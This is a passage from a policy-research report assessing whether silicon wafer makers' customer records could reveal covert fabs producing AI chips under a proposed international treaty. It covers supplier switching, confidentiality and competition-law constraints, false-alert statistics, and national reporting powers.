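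Buyers switched suppliers most for hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exports of it to South Korea fell to almost nothing in August and September. By October, about three months after the controls began, the screen maker LG Display had moved to a Korean source and SK hynix was using some Korean material in production. Some of the replacement supply came from companies already in the business, such as Soulbrain, which had supplied South Korean chipmakers before the dispute and expanded its output. The most demanding grades took longer. SK Materials, another Korean company, began mass-producing very pure hydrogen fluoride gas only in June 2020, almost a year after the controls began.

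Photoresist buyers largely stayed with Japanese companies. Japan approved the first shipment in early August, about five weeks into the dispute, and Samsung reportedly obtained some from a Japanese-owned venture in Belgium. No large South Korean chipmaker announced that it had stopped production for lack of any of the three materials. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

It is debatable how far the 2019 case applies to wafers. A fab can blend, filter and test a liquid chemical in small batches, and a bad batch may spoil only one step. A wafer stays under the circuit through the entire process, so problems with it take longer to appear. But a handful of established companies already make 300 mm wafers to similar standards, while the most advanced photoresists have secret recipes that few companies can copy. Wafers are probably harder to replace than the acid used to clean screens and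 easier to replace than those photoresists. The 2019 case does show that buyers facing a hostile government will start testing substitutes at once, and that three months is enough for some of them.

### How slow is a switch?

A fab can switch between suppliers it has already approved in about the time delivery takes. That can be days if the second supplier has the right wafers in stock, but it is several weeks if the supplier has to make them, because crystal growing, slicing and polishing cannot be hurried much. In 2011, the limit was capacity. A wafer maker has to choose whom to serve first in a shortage, and the iSuppli analyst quoted in The Columbian expected Shin-Etsu to favour its most important customers, such as Toshiba, TSMC and Elpida. A fab with a long history and a signed contract can therefore switch faster than a small buyer whose approvals are just as complete.

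In normal times, the best available estimate for qualifying a new supplier is three to six months if the plant belongs to an established maker, and a year or more is plausible if the fab has never dealt with the company. Long-term agreements can delay the start. A chipmaker that has promised to take most of its wafers from existing suppliers until 2030 has little use for another one before then, unless its own production grows. The whole change, from first samples to a large share of the fab's purchases, could easily take several years, and the case for wafer monitoring relies on fabs changing suppliers this slowly and deliberately.

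A reasonable estimate is that a fab needs one to three months to switch to a new wafer supplier in an emergency. The low end is based on chipmakers that began looking for new suppliers in March 2011, which had found them by early April but were still testing their wafers. The high end is roughly how long stocks would last in 2011, and how long the first users of Korean hydrogen fluoride needed in 2019. A fab that switches faster than that must put the new wafers into production before it has seen finished advanced chips made from them. It would have to rely on surface inspection, test structures and the supplier's reputation, and risk having to throw away a few weeks' output. A fab willing to skip even these checks could start as soon as the wafers arrived.

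A government rushing to make forbidden chips would behave more like a fab in an emergency than like Micron negotiating a ten-year contract. Its main difficulty might be getting enough wafers. Chen (2026) reported in *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* that GlobalWafers' factories were running close to full in August 2026 and that the company was starting a new round of talks on long-term agreements. A newcomer without a contract would have to wait, pay a high spot price or try a maker with spare capacity. Siltronic still had too little demand for its Singapore plant in early 2026, so it might have accepted an unfamiliar customer with cash.

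## What do wafer makers know about their customers, and why is it secret?

A wafer maker knows how many wafers each customer orders, their specifications and where they are delivered, and it usually has a forecast of the customer's future orders. The names of the largest customers are often public, but volumes, prices, specifications and delivery sites are not, because they would show rivals how much a chipmaker plans to produce and how it buys. Contracts protect this information, and competition law limits what wafer makers may tell one another.

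### What the records contain

Wafer makers keep customer information in several departments. Siltronic serves its customers through key account teams with staff from sales, application technology, process technology, quality management and logistics. An inspector would probably have to ask each department for its records.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and forecasts | How many wafers the customer expects to use in the coming months | Forecasts are estimates, and customers revise them |
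| Specifications | Often whether the wafers suit memory, processors or power chips | They do not identify AI chips |
| Sample shipments | That a fab is preparing a new process or testing a new supplier | A buyer in a hurry may skip samples |
| Quality certificates | Which plant made a batch, and its measured properties | They end at the wafer maker's door |
| Delivery addresses | Which site received the wafers | The site may be a warehouse |
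| Invoices | Quantity, price and who pays | The payer may be in another country |
| Stock held for the customer | How fast the customer uses wafers | Only some customers have such an arrangement |
| Engineers' visit reports | Which problems a fab has, and on which process | Coverage is patchy |

A wafer's specification may rule out its use in AI chips, but it cannot confirm it. SunEdison Semiconductor published a list matching its products to their uses. It sold a type called Perfect Silicon only for memory chips. It sold high-resistivity polished wafers only for radio and power devices, and nobody needs a radio-frequency wafer to make a processor. But it sold standard polished wafers for memory, logic and analogue chips, and a phone processor and an AI processor can start on the same wafer.

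Orders tell an inspector more when the supply contract is strict about quantities. In 2015, SunEdison Semiconductor sold wafers under loose agreements that contained only estimated quantities, so a gap between estimate and delivery meant little. One *Solar Wafer Supply Agreement*, for wafers used in solar panels, gives a better baseline because it sets both a minimum and a target quantity for each year. A customer that keeps buying well above its target has either found new business or started an undisclosed production line.

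The visit reports may be the most underrated of these records. SunEdison Semiconductor's field engineers qualified new products and helped customers solve problems with the company's wafers. To solve these problems, an engineer needs to know which process the wafers are used in. A fab that wanted to hide a production line would have to do without this help or invent a cover story for every complaint.

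### When the buyer is not the user

An invoice identifies whoever pays, which may not be the fab that uses the wafers. For example, the German parent company Siltronic AG bills a customer directly if the customer is in Europe or Taiwan, or asks to buy from the parent. Otherwise, it sells the wafers to subsidiaries, which resell them. Plants abroad also sell wafers to the parent when the parent bills the customer.

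When Siltronic makes a wafer in Singapore for TSMC, the Singapore company sells it to Siltronic AG, the German parent, which bills TSMC, although the wafer itself need not pass through Germany. When the plant in Freiberg, in eastern Germany, makes a wafer for a fab in China, Siltronic AG's accounts would normally show a sale to a subsidiary, and the fab's name would appear only in the subsidiary's books. An authority that collected only the German parent's invoices would therefore miss many end customers. If it collected invoices from every company in the group, it would count some wafers twice. Delivery papers avoid both problems if they give the final address.

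Customers also pay for wafers after delivery when the stock is on consignment. The wafer maker keeps an agreed quantity of wafers at the customer's fab, or at a storage site the customer chooses, and charges for them only when ownership passes. SunEdison Semiconductor had $15.8 million of such stock at the end of 2015, down from $20.1 million a year earlier. At the average wafer price for 2015, the 2015 stock was equivalent to roughly 200,000 wafers of 300 mm. The company also made smaller wafers and spread the stock over several customers, but a line starting 10,000 wafers a month could run on that quantity for more than a year and a half.

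Consignment gives an inspectorate better information than invoices do about how quickly a customer uses wafers, because the wafer maker still owns the stock and has to count it. But if the stock sits in a warehouse that serves several fabs, the wafer maker may not know which of them took the wafers.

Some wafers pass through another manufacturer before they reach a chipmaker. SunEdison Semiconductor sold mainly to chipmakers but also, to a lesser extent, to companies that customise wafers. Such a company may add a layer to a wafer and resell it, and then only that company knows which fab received it. Any reporting duty would have to cover these intermediaries, or a hidden fab could buy from one.

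### What is already public

Siltronic names its top three customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, but does not publish their shares of its sales. SunEdison Semiconductor listed its ten largest customers in 2015: GlobalFoundries, Infineon, Intel, Micron, NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments, TSMC and United Microelectronics. It also disclosed that Samsung accounted for 21 percent of sales, TSMC for 14 percent and STMicroelectronics for 11 percent, and that no other customer exceeded 10 percent.

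Company reporting rules commonly set a threshold of 10 percent of revenue for disclosing major customers, but they differ on whether the company must name them. The international accounting standards that Siltronic follows require it to disclose the revenue from any customer above the threshold but allow it to withhold the name. Japanese standards require the name too. This rule reveals SUMCO's biggest customers, because SUMCO makes little except wafers. It reveals much less about the customers of Shin-Etsu, a large chemical group that also makes PVC, because a chipmaker would have to buy a huge quantity of wafers to account for a tenth of the group's sales.

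Taiwan's rules for annual reports require GlobalWafers to list each customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of its sales, with the amounts. The company may use a code in place of a customer's name if a contract forbids naming the customer. SK Siltron has no publicly traded shares, but accounting rules on related parties still require it to disclose sales to companies in its own group. SK Siltron's accounts should therefore include its sales to SK hynix for the years when both belonged to the same group.

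Public reports cover well-known customers and would not expose a hidden fab, which would be far too small a customer. For Siltronic, 10 percent of sales in 2025 was about €135 million. A line starting 10,000 wafers a month would spend about $14 million a year on wafers, or only about 1 percent of Siltronic's sales. Small, unfamiliar customers like this appear only in the internal records.

### What the rest would reveal

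A chipmaker uses one prime wafer for each wafer of chips it starts, so its wafer orders and forecasts closely match its actual and planned production. A rival that saw these figures could tell months ahead that the chipmaker was about to expand, and could cut prices or sign up customers first. If the chipmaker's own customers knew that it had cut its wafer forecast by a fifth, they would know that it had idle machines and would ask for a discount.

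Disclosing the records would also weaken the chipmaker's position in price negotiations with its wafer suppliers. A buyer with three approved suppliers gets a good price partly because none of them knows exactly how much it buys from the other two, or what it pays them. A supplier that learned it was providing 70 percent of a fab's wafers, with no other maker able to replace it quickly, would have little reason to lower its price.

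Wafer makers have a reason for secrecy too. SEMI (2016) reported that worldwide sales of semiconductor wafers fell from $12.1 billion in 2007 to $7.2 billion in 2015, although the area shipped rose by a fifth, so the average price per square inch halved. In such a market, a wafer maker does not want one customer to find out what another pays.

Specifications also contain technical secrets. A tighter flatness limit can mean a fab is moving to finer circuits. A change from polished to epitaxial wafers, or an unusual resistivity, gives competitors' engineers a hint about the transistors. Each hint is small, but a chipmaker may have spent years finding an oxygen level that improves its yield, and a competitor could read that number in the specification.

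The law usually protects such secrets only if their owner tries to keep them. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive, for example, protects information only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A chipmaker that let its suppliers talk freely about its orders could lose that protection, so it has a legal reason to require confidentiality clauses.

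### What supply contracts allow

Long-term supply contracts for semiconductor wafers rarely become public. Some contracts for solar wafers and raw silicon are public because American securities law requires listed companies to file agreements that are important to investors. One is Hemlock Semiconductor and SunPower's *Long-Term Supply Agreement*, for silicon used in solar panels. According to a notice at the top, the companies removed the confidential parts from the public copy and filed them separately with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The *Solar Wafer Supply Agreement* (2006) between MEMC, an American wafer maker, and Gintech, a Taiwanese solar company, is also marked for confidential treatment.

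Contract terms can also be secret. MEMC removed even the definition of "New Products" from the public text of a joint-venture contract. MEMC and Conergy's *Termination Agreement* (2012), which covers the end of a wafer supply contract, includes a section on its own confidentiality.

Under a typical confidentiality clause in a supply contract, each side promises to use the other's information only for the contract and to show it only to staff and advisers who need it. The promise does not cover information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. There is usually also an exception for disclosure required by law, by a court or by a regulator. Many clauses require the company to warn its partner before such a disclosure, where the law allows, so that the partner can object or ask for the information to stay sealed.

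That pattern has two consequences for wafer monitoring. First, a wafer maker that voluntarily gave customer records to an inspectorate would probably be in breach of contract, while one that obeyed a reporting law would probably be safe. Wafer makers therefore have a reason to prefer compulsion to a voluntary scheme, though whether their governments can compel them is a separate legal question. Second, if a supplier must warn a customer before reporting its orders, the owner of a hidden fab will learn that inspectors are interested. A reporting law would have to forbid such warnings, or make reporting so routine that the owner could learn nothing from a warning.

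A treaty could also require the owners of declared fabs to consent to their wafer suppliers sharing confidential information about them with the inspectorate. The owner of an undeclared fab would not consent, but once every other large buyer had done so, a buyer that had not would attract attention.

The American filings are a modest precedent for showing a regulator more than the public sees. Hemlock Semiconductor and SunPower kept their contract terms from competitors but gave the SEC the full text. The precedent has been weaker since 2019, when the SEC began letting companies black out many of these terms without first filing the complete version, although its staff can still ask for it. The SEC also wanted the contracts in order to protect investors, and it had no need to compare one customer's purchases across several suppliers, which a treaty inspectorate would do.

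### The competition-law problem

Competition lawyers also worry about comparing customers across suppliers. There are only five large wafer makers, and each is normally tempted to cut its price to take orders from the others, as long as rivals are slow to notice. If every maker received a monthly table of the others' sales to each chipmaker, a price cut that won a contract would show up within weeks as a shift in sales from one maker to another, and rivals could match it at once. The price-cutter would gain little, so it might not bother, and prices would stay high without any agreement to fix them.

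Competition authorities have acted against such exchanges. In 1992 the European Commission ruled against a scheme in the United Kingdom that gave tractor makers detailed data on one another's sales and market shares, and the European Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 1998. The tractor market was concentrated too, and the authorities did not need to prove that the companies had discussed prices.

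In its *Antitrust Reminder*, SEMI tells members not to exchange information about prices, production, capacity, inventories, market shares or individual companies' plans for customers and territories. The ban also covers social gatherings around meetings and applies "even in jest". SEMI acknowledges that its guidelines may go somewhat further than the law, but wafer makers' staff still work under them. SEMI's *By-Laws* (2017) for its electronic materials group, which includes the silicon makers, require every meeting of the group to follow antitrust guidelines.

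A report that goes only to a government or an inspectorate doesn't reach competitors, but the inspectors' questions can reveal confidential information to them. If an inspector asks one wafer maker why a certain customer's orders have dropped by half, the wafer maker can guess that the customer has moved to a rival, and perhaps to which one. Publishing detailed results would have the same effect. To avoid this, inspectors would need to ask every supplier the same routine questions, whether or not they suspected anything, or use technical methods that keep the underlying figures hidden even from the inspectors.

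Sino-American Silicon Products, the parent company of Siltronic's competitor GlobalWafers, held 13.67 percent of Siltronic at the end of 2025. A shareholder has no general right to see customer files, and nothing suggests that this one sees Siltronic's. But a treaty body that gave Siltronic information about the whole market would be giving it to a company partly owned by a competitor's parent.

### The statistics that wafer makers already pool

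Wafer makers do share data in one form that competition law tolerates. Members of SEMI's Silicon Manufacturers Group report their shipments every month and their revenue every quarter. SEMI adds up the figures and gives the combined report to the companies that contribute. The report has separate figures for wafers shipped to North America, Japan, Europe and Taiwan. The only other category is "Other Pacific", so South Korea and China have no figures of their own, although SEMI lists both separately in its data on chip-making equipment.

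SEMI has used an independent firm, DMA Financial Services, to keep members' figures confidential, according to an older SEMI description of the programmes. Companies filled in a standard form and sent it to the firm, which checked the figures for accuracy and confidentiality and passed only summaries to SEMI. Chipmakers use a similar method for their own sales figures. The chip industry's statistics body, WSTS, appoints outside agents to collect and combine the data and never receives any single member's revenue, according to its *Information Management* (2025).

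SEMI's data programmes do not track suppliers' market shares, but SEMI also sells a report, *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor* (2022), that ranks the top five wafer makers by revenue. The report relies instead on public announcements, securities filings and visits to companies. An inspectorate could buy it for a few thousand dollars and learn which suppliers are large, but not who buys from them.

The public sees even less than the members do. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* gives one worldwide total per quarter, in millions of square inches. Like the 2011 figures, it combines wafers of every type and size. SEMI (2026) reported that shipments grew 5.8 percent in 2025, to 12,973 million square inches, while revenue fell 1.2 percent, to $11.4 billion. The average price therefore fell 6 to 7 percent, to about 88 cents per square inch, or about $97 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. That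 average does not show the difference in price between an expensive epitaxial wafer and a cheap test wafer.

A hidden fab would be too small to notice in these totals. A line starting 10,000 wafers a month uses about 3.3 million square inches of silicon a quarter. Worldwide shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 3,756 million square inches, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), so the line would account for less than a tenth of one percent. Shipments rose 5.1 percent from the previous quarter, an increase more than fifty times the line's consumption.

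SEMI lists seven members of the Silicon Manufacturers Group: the five large makers, Wafer Works of Taiwan and Okmetic of Finland. None is based in mainland China, although Okmetic belongs to China's National Silicon Industry Group, so the pool also lacks the data an inspectorate would most want. A Chinese fab that bought only from domestic suppliers would probably add nothing to the worldwide total.

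## Would an undeclared fab show up in the records?

Wafer makers' records would probably expose a new hidden fab that bought directly from a company in the reporting scheme, because the wafers would go to an unfamiliar customer or address. The records probably wouldn't reveal that a declared fab was ordering slightly more wafers than it needed and passing the surplus to a hidden production line. A small surplus could be enough, since a hundred thousand AI processors take only about 3,200 wafers, roughly what a large fab uses in a day. A state with its own wafer makers could avoid the records.

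### The argument and its premises

The argument for detection has four premises:

1. Fabs change wafer suppliers slowly.
2. A change leaves traces with both the old supplier and the new one.
3. Inspectors see those traces.
4. Innocent changes are rare, so each trace is worth investigating.

Fabs take a long time to qualify a wafer supplier mainly when they aren't in a hurry. A reckless buyer can start production when the wafers arrive and have finished chips about three months later. If wafer makers reported at the end of each quarter and the inspectorate needed another month to compare the reports, a buyer that took its first delivery early in the quarter would have finished chips before anyone questioned the order. Monthly reports would leave inspectors some time to act.

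When a customer changes wafer suppliers, the new supplier always has a trace of the change, because it has to ship the wafers. The old supplier sees only falling orders, which can have many causes. In SUMCO's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chairman Mayuki Hashimoto blamed weak sales of 200 mm wafers partly on China's turn to local production. SUMCO's customers outside China were losing business to Chinese chipmakers, so they needed fewer wafers. An inspector looking only at SUMCO's order book could have mistaken the drop in orders for customers moving to another supplier.

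Whether inspectors would see the traces depends on laws and on the companies' cooperation. Even if the five large wafer makers cooperated fully, they supply only about three quarters of the world's wafers. A government hiding a fab would look for a supplier that did not report rather than choose one at random, so the chance of detection depends less on the share of wafers the scheme covers than on whether anyone outside it makes a usable wafer.

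The premise that innocent changes are rare is the weakest of the four. Siltronic's new Singapore plant won approvals from "numerous customers" in 2025, and those alone would have set off many alerts. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Siltron begins 300mm wafer production at KRW2.3 trillion Gumi plant* that SK Siltron began shipping 300 mm wafers in July 2026 from a 2.3 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) expansion of its plant in Gumi, South Korea. Its customers may have to approve wafers from the new lines too. If Micron and GlobalWafers carry out their ten-year agreement, GlobalWafers' records will show a large but innocent increase, and a rival's may show a fall.

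Market shares also shift without a single large deal. Analyst Phelix Lee expected SUMCO to lose share to GlobalWafers and to new Chinese makers in *3436*, Morningstar's November 2026 profile of the company. Lee also reported that wafer makers had ruled out signing new long-term agreements soon because prices were too low. Until they sign, many fabs will remain free to move orders between suppliers.

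### A declared fab that changes supplier

Lock-in matters most when a declared fab changes supplier, but such a change is poor evidence of cheating. A fab with a hidden production line would normally prefer to keep its supplier, because it knows those wafers work and qualifying another supplier's would create new records. It would have a reason to switch if it wanted to hide purchases, either by moving them to a wafer maker that did not report or by dividing them so that no single supplier saw the total.

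Inspectors could look for a switch to an outside supplier by comparing a fab's purchases with its production. Suppose a declared fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, and its reported purchases fall by a third while its output stays the same. The missing wafers must come from stock or from a supplier outside the scheme. Because the fab is open to inspection, inspectors can check the wafers in its storeroom, which often carry a code identifying their maker. Inspectors would need the wafer makers' sales figures and access to the fab, but the speed of the switch would not matter.

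A change in the type of wafer a fab orders may reveal more than a change of supplier. A fab declared as a maker of power chips has little use for wafers specified for advanced processors, so an order for them would suggest that it was converting a line. But legitimate fabs change their plans too. On SUMCO's earnings call for the end of 2025, managers discussed TSMC's move to 3-nanometre chips at its site in Kumamoto, Japan, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm. Under a treaty, TSMC would have declared such a move in advance, and the wafer orders would confirm the declaration. Inspectors would have reason to worry if a fab's orders changed without a matching change in its declaration.

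### A new buyer with no history

A new hidden fab has no old supplier to leave, so lock-in neither slows nor exposes it. Qualification helps inspectors only through the samples and audits that a careful new customer would request. A new fab also uses wafers for months while its engineers tune the machines, so its account with a wafer supplier could exist for a year or more before it made many good processors.

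The size of the account would not attract attention. At the yields assumed in the example below, a fab making 100,000 AI processors a year would need about 265 wafers a month for them. That is eleven boxes, since wafer makers usually ship 300 mm wafers in boxes of 25. At $120 a wafer, the monthly bill would be about $32,000, which a research institute or a pilot line might also spend. A hidden fab would probably buy several times as much, because it would also need test wafers and perhaps wafers for memory chips. Even so, it would be among the supplier's smallest customers.

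The delivery address would be much more useful. Few buyers outside the chip industry need 300 mm prime wafers, and under a treaty every legitimate fab would be on the inspectorate's list. The inspectorate could therefore ask about every delivery to an unlisted address. Most of these addresses would belong to laboratories, equipment makers and warehouses, which could register once, and inspectors could visit the few that bought regularly. This would work even if the buyer had skipped samples and audits, because the wafers would still have to be delivered somewhere.

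A government that knew about the rule would have wafers for its hidden fab delivered to an address already on the list. The most convenient address would be a declared fab under its own control.

### A declared fab that orders too much

A declared fab that passes wafers to an undeclared one needs no new supplier, account or address, and it can order a type of wafer it approved years ago. Its supplier sees only a familiar customer buying a little more. Inspectors would have to notice the extra quantity, so the records work better the larger that quantity is.

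Nvidia's H100 processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, and about 63 chips of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. If half of them work, each wafer yields about 31 good chips, and 100,000 good chips take about 3,200 wafers. If only a quarter work, 100,000 good chips take twice as many wafers. Suppose the declared fab uses 100,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year, and buys them all from one supplier.

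| Good processors | Share that work | Wafers needed | Share of the fab's yearly purchases | Weight of the wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 3,200 | 0.26% | 0.4 tonnes |
| 100,000 | 25% | 6,300 | 0.53% | 0.8 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 31,700 | 2.6% | 4 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 63,500 | 5.3% | 8 tonnes |

A hundred thousand such processors would be a serious violation. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about seven hours. Yet the wafers needed to make them would weigh less than half a tonne and fit in one small lorry.

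Ordinary swings in demand are far larger than the diversion. SEMI (2026) reported that worldwide wafer shipments rose 9.1 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and another 5.1 percent in the third. If the fab's purchases had grown at those rates, its quarterly order of 300,000 wafers would have risen by about 27,000 in one quarter and more than 15,000 in the next. Either increase would have hidden the 3,200 diverted wafers. A single company's orders probably vary more than the world total, where one customer's increase often offsets another's cut. SUMCO's sales rose 12 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although that figure also reflects prices and exchange rates.

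Some of the swings come from the timing of sales rather than from demand. Hashimoto believed that wafer makers and chipmakers whose financial year ends in March had held back business early in 2025 to start the new financial year more strongly. SUMCO's own sales for the second quarter were slightly above its forecast, partly because of when ships arrived.

A rough statistical test shows what an inspectorate could hope to detect. Suppose the fab's monthly purchases vary around its forecast with a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 5 percent, and that each month is independent of the others. Over a year the variations partly cancel out:

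5% ÷ √12 ≈ 1.4%, or about 17,000 wafers

The diversion of 3,200 wafers is less than a fifth of that typical variation. Even if the fab repeated it every year for five years, the total would be less than half of the typical variation over that period. At the higher yield, the wafers for a million chips come to about 1.8 standard deviations. An alarm set at two standard deviations would miss them slightly more often than not, and each year it would also go off for about one in 44 fabs that had diverted nothing. At the lower yield, the million chips would usually trigger the alarm. But real swings tend to last for several quarters, so yearly totals vary more than this calculation assumes, and even the largest diversion would be harder to detect.

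Wafer stocks make the comparison harder still. Hashimoto told analysts that customers were starting more wafers without buying more, because they were using up the surplus from large long-term agreements made when business was good. The newsletter Semicon Alpha reported that strict contracts had forced chipmakers to accept wafers they did not need, which pushed stocks to record levels. By mid-2026, some customers were adding to their stocks because they feared shortages, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A fab that wanted to order too much could give the same explanation, which would be true of most of its peers.

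Inspectors with access to the declared fab could do better by balancing its books:

unexplained wafers = wafers received − wafers started − wafers scrapped or used in tests − increase in stock

The wafer maker's records would give an independent figure for wafers received, so the fab could not simply leave a delivery out of its own accounts. Scher and Thiergart envisaged inspections that included audits of a fab's inventory, which would help to check the stock. The fab would still control most of the evidence on scrap. If it broke or rejected 1 percent of its wafers before processing but declared 1.3 percent, it could hide 3,600 missing wafers. The balance would reveal a diversion of 60,000 wafers unless the fab falsified its records on a much larger scale.

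Memory chips increase the number of wafers needed. Suppose each processor needs 40 memory chips of 110 square millimetres and 70 percent of the chips made are usable. The memory for a hundred thousand processors would then take about 10,000 more wafers, three times as many as the processors themselves require. A government could spread these wafers across a memory maker's orders, where they would again be a small share, or it could divert finished memory chips and need no extra wafers.

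### How many alerts would be false?

An inspectorate would receive far more innocent alerts than real ones, because supplier changes are common and hidden fabs would be very rare. No public source counts supplier changes or new wafer accounts, so the numbers in this second example are also illustrative. Suppose 200 fabs use 300 mm wafers, and each adds or drops a supplier's plant for some product twice a year, making 400 changes. Suppose wafer makers also open 50 new accounts or delivery addresses a year. If the inspectorate compares all 450 events with the fabs' declarations and finds no satisfactory explanation for a tenth of them, it has 45 false alerts a year.

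Now assume a one-in-five chance that in a given year some government is starting a hidden fab that buys as a new customer from a reporting supplier. If the scheme flags such a fab 60 percent of the time, it will produce 0.12 real alerts a year on average, or about one every eight years. The share of alerts that are real is

real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts) = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 45) ≈ 0.3%

A narrower rule would do much better than the broad one. The table compares the two, along with a version in which inspectors visit each delivery address and clear four out of five innocent buyers.

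| What triggers an alert | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Any unexplained supplier change or new account | 45 | 0.3%, or 1 in 380 |
| Unexplained new accounts and addresses only | 5 | 2.3%, or 1 in 43 |
| The same, after a visit to the address | 1 | 11%, or 1 in 9 |

On these assumptions, supplier changes produce eight ninths of the false alerts and none of the real ones. An inspectorate would therefore do better to leave supplier changes to its routine checks on declared fabs and investigate only unfamiliar buyers. This weakens the case for wafer monitoring, because the fact that fabs switch suppliers slowly was meant to be one of its main strengths.

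The assumptions could easily be too generous. Fabs approve wafers product by product, so the true number of changes could be ten times higher. New accounts may also become more common. SEMI (2026) reported that billings for chip-making equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45 percent higher than a year earlier, and some of those machines will go into new fabs with no purchasing history.

The scheme can still be useful even if few of its alerts are real. Forty-five alerts a year is less than one a week, and a short exchange of letters could resolve most of them. A fab with an honest reason for changing its supplier will have test results and an approval file to prove it. But if a government treated every alert as an accusation, the scheme would produce hundreds of false accusations for each hidden fab it found, and other governments would soon stop taking it seriously.

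### What the records miss

Domestic wafers are the largest gap in the records. *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality* (Hsiao, 2026) covers results that seven Chinese wafer producers published in the second half of August 2026. Five of them supply the chip industry and two make wafers for solar panels, and several had moved from losses to reported profits. SUMCO's chairman said in 2025 that Chinese memory makers mostly used Chinese wafers, and admitted that his company could not see that market clearly. If SUMCO cannot estimate these purchases with confidence, its records will be little help to an inspectorate.

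Chinese wafers may not yet suit every process. According to SUMCO's *Earnings Call Transcript* for the third quarter of 2025, the company did not consider Chinese competitors a significant threat in wafers for the most advanced chips. SUMCO has a commercial interest in believing this, and it was describing what commercial customers would accept. A government willing to accept a lower yield might find the same wafers good enough. This gap in the records would close only if Chinese wafer makers also reported, which China would have to agree to as a party to the treaty.

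Stockpiled wafers would let an undeclared fab run for a time without showing up in the records. Barnett (2026) warned in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing power beforehand. Blank wafers are far cheaper to stockpile than processors. At $120 each, the 31,700 wafers needed for a million processors would cost less than $4 million. Their surfaces pick up contamination in storage, but a fab can clean them again. Chipmakers already hold large legitimate stocks. A fab that used 100,000 wafers a month and kept one month's supply would have enough silicon for about three million processors at the higher yield. To limit stockpiling, inspectors would have to count the wafers in every declared fab and warehouse when the treaty began, but they would miss any that a government had already moved.

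Intermediaries, such as companies that customise wafers and resell them, can hide the final buyer from the wafer maker. Even if they had to report too, each additional company reporting would make errors and have its own reasons to withhold customers' names.

A fab that uses wafers without qualifying them leaves no sample orders or audit files, but it has a lower yield. In the first example, a fall in yield from 50 to 25 percent doubles the number of wafers needed, which adds about $380,000 to the cost of 100,000 chips. A government would hardly notice that expense. The lost machine time would matter more, because the fab would have to run twice as many wafers through its lithography machines for the same output. A hidden fab with few machines would therefore have some reason to qualify its wafers.

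### Could anyone build a covert fab at all?

Several researchers think that covert advanced fabs are infeasible today for reasons unrelated to wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten pointed out how few companies a state would have to replace or deceive. These companies include ASML and the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also include TSMC, which dominates both the production of advanced processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory. Scher and Thiergart judged that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult. Barnett considered whether a new manufacturing method could remove the need for huge factories, but thought this unlikely in the near term because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

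If they are right, wafer records only have to add to what inspectors learn about hidden fabs from satellites, equipment sales and informants. Scher and colleagues took this approach to existing chips, combining supply-chain tracking with intelligence gathering, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites.

Even a weak signal can add useful evidence. In the false-alarm example, a hidden fab triggers an alert 60 percent of the time and an innocent new account does so 10 percent of the time, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hidden fab by six. Suppose satellite images and equipment records have already led inspectors to estimate a 10 percent chance that a particular site is a hidden fab. If wafer deliveries to that site then trigger an alert, the probability rises to 40 percent, which is enough to justify a visit. If every wafer maker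 reports and no alert appears, the probability falls to just under 5 percent. In a country with its own wafer makers outside the scheme, the absence of an alert would be almost no evidence against a hidden fab.

However, wafer records help most with detecting a new fab, where other methods are also strongest. A large new fab needs a special building, a great deal of electricity and machines from a handful of manufacturers. A hidden line inside a declared fab needs no new building, power supply or machines, and is the hardest case for wafer records, as the diversion of 0.26 percent showed. Inspectors walking through the building would be a better defence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggested adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The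 proposal was for data centres, but the same check would suit a fab.

A government that wanted secret computing power might start by hiding existing chips rather than building a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten cited estimates that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They thought much of the rest could be traced too, but that perhaps a million chips would stay unaccounted for. Hiding some of those would be easier than secretly making 100,000 new ones, and Barnett also considered new production much easier to track than chips already sold. Wafer monitoring would matter more later, once the hidden chips had worn out or become obsolete.

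If simpler factories have become good enough by then, covert fabs may be easier to build, and the records would be less useful for finding them. Such factories would use older processes, for which usable wafers are easier to find outside the records. In 2025, Hashimoto saw no sign of recovery in the market for wafers used in 28- and 40-nanometre logic chips, where customers still had large stocks. Chinese wafer makers are also more competitive in older processes than in the newest ones.

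## Could Japan, Germany and South Korea make their wafer makers report?

Japan, Germany and South Korea could probably all require their wafer makers to report customer records, but each would need a new law to do it properly. The main obstacle is the governments' limited power to collect and share the data. Their parliaments granted the existing powers to prevent shortages or to police exports, and none of these clearly allows a ministry to pass a company's customer list to an international inspectorate. Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle because it generally allows disclosures that another law requires. All three countries could model the new law on those they already use to carry out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

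Four of the five large wafer makers have their headquarters in Japan, Germany or South Korea. Neither the companies nor the governments appear to have taken a public position on giving customer records to an arms-control body, so their likely attitudes can only be inferred.

### Japan

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects business information that is useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret. A wafer maker's customer list normally qualifies. Leaking it can bring up to ten years in prison, but only if the leaker intends to profit wrongly or to harm the owner. A company that answers a ministry's lawful request has neither intention.

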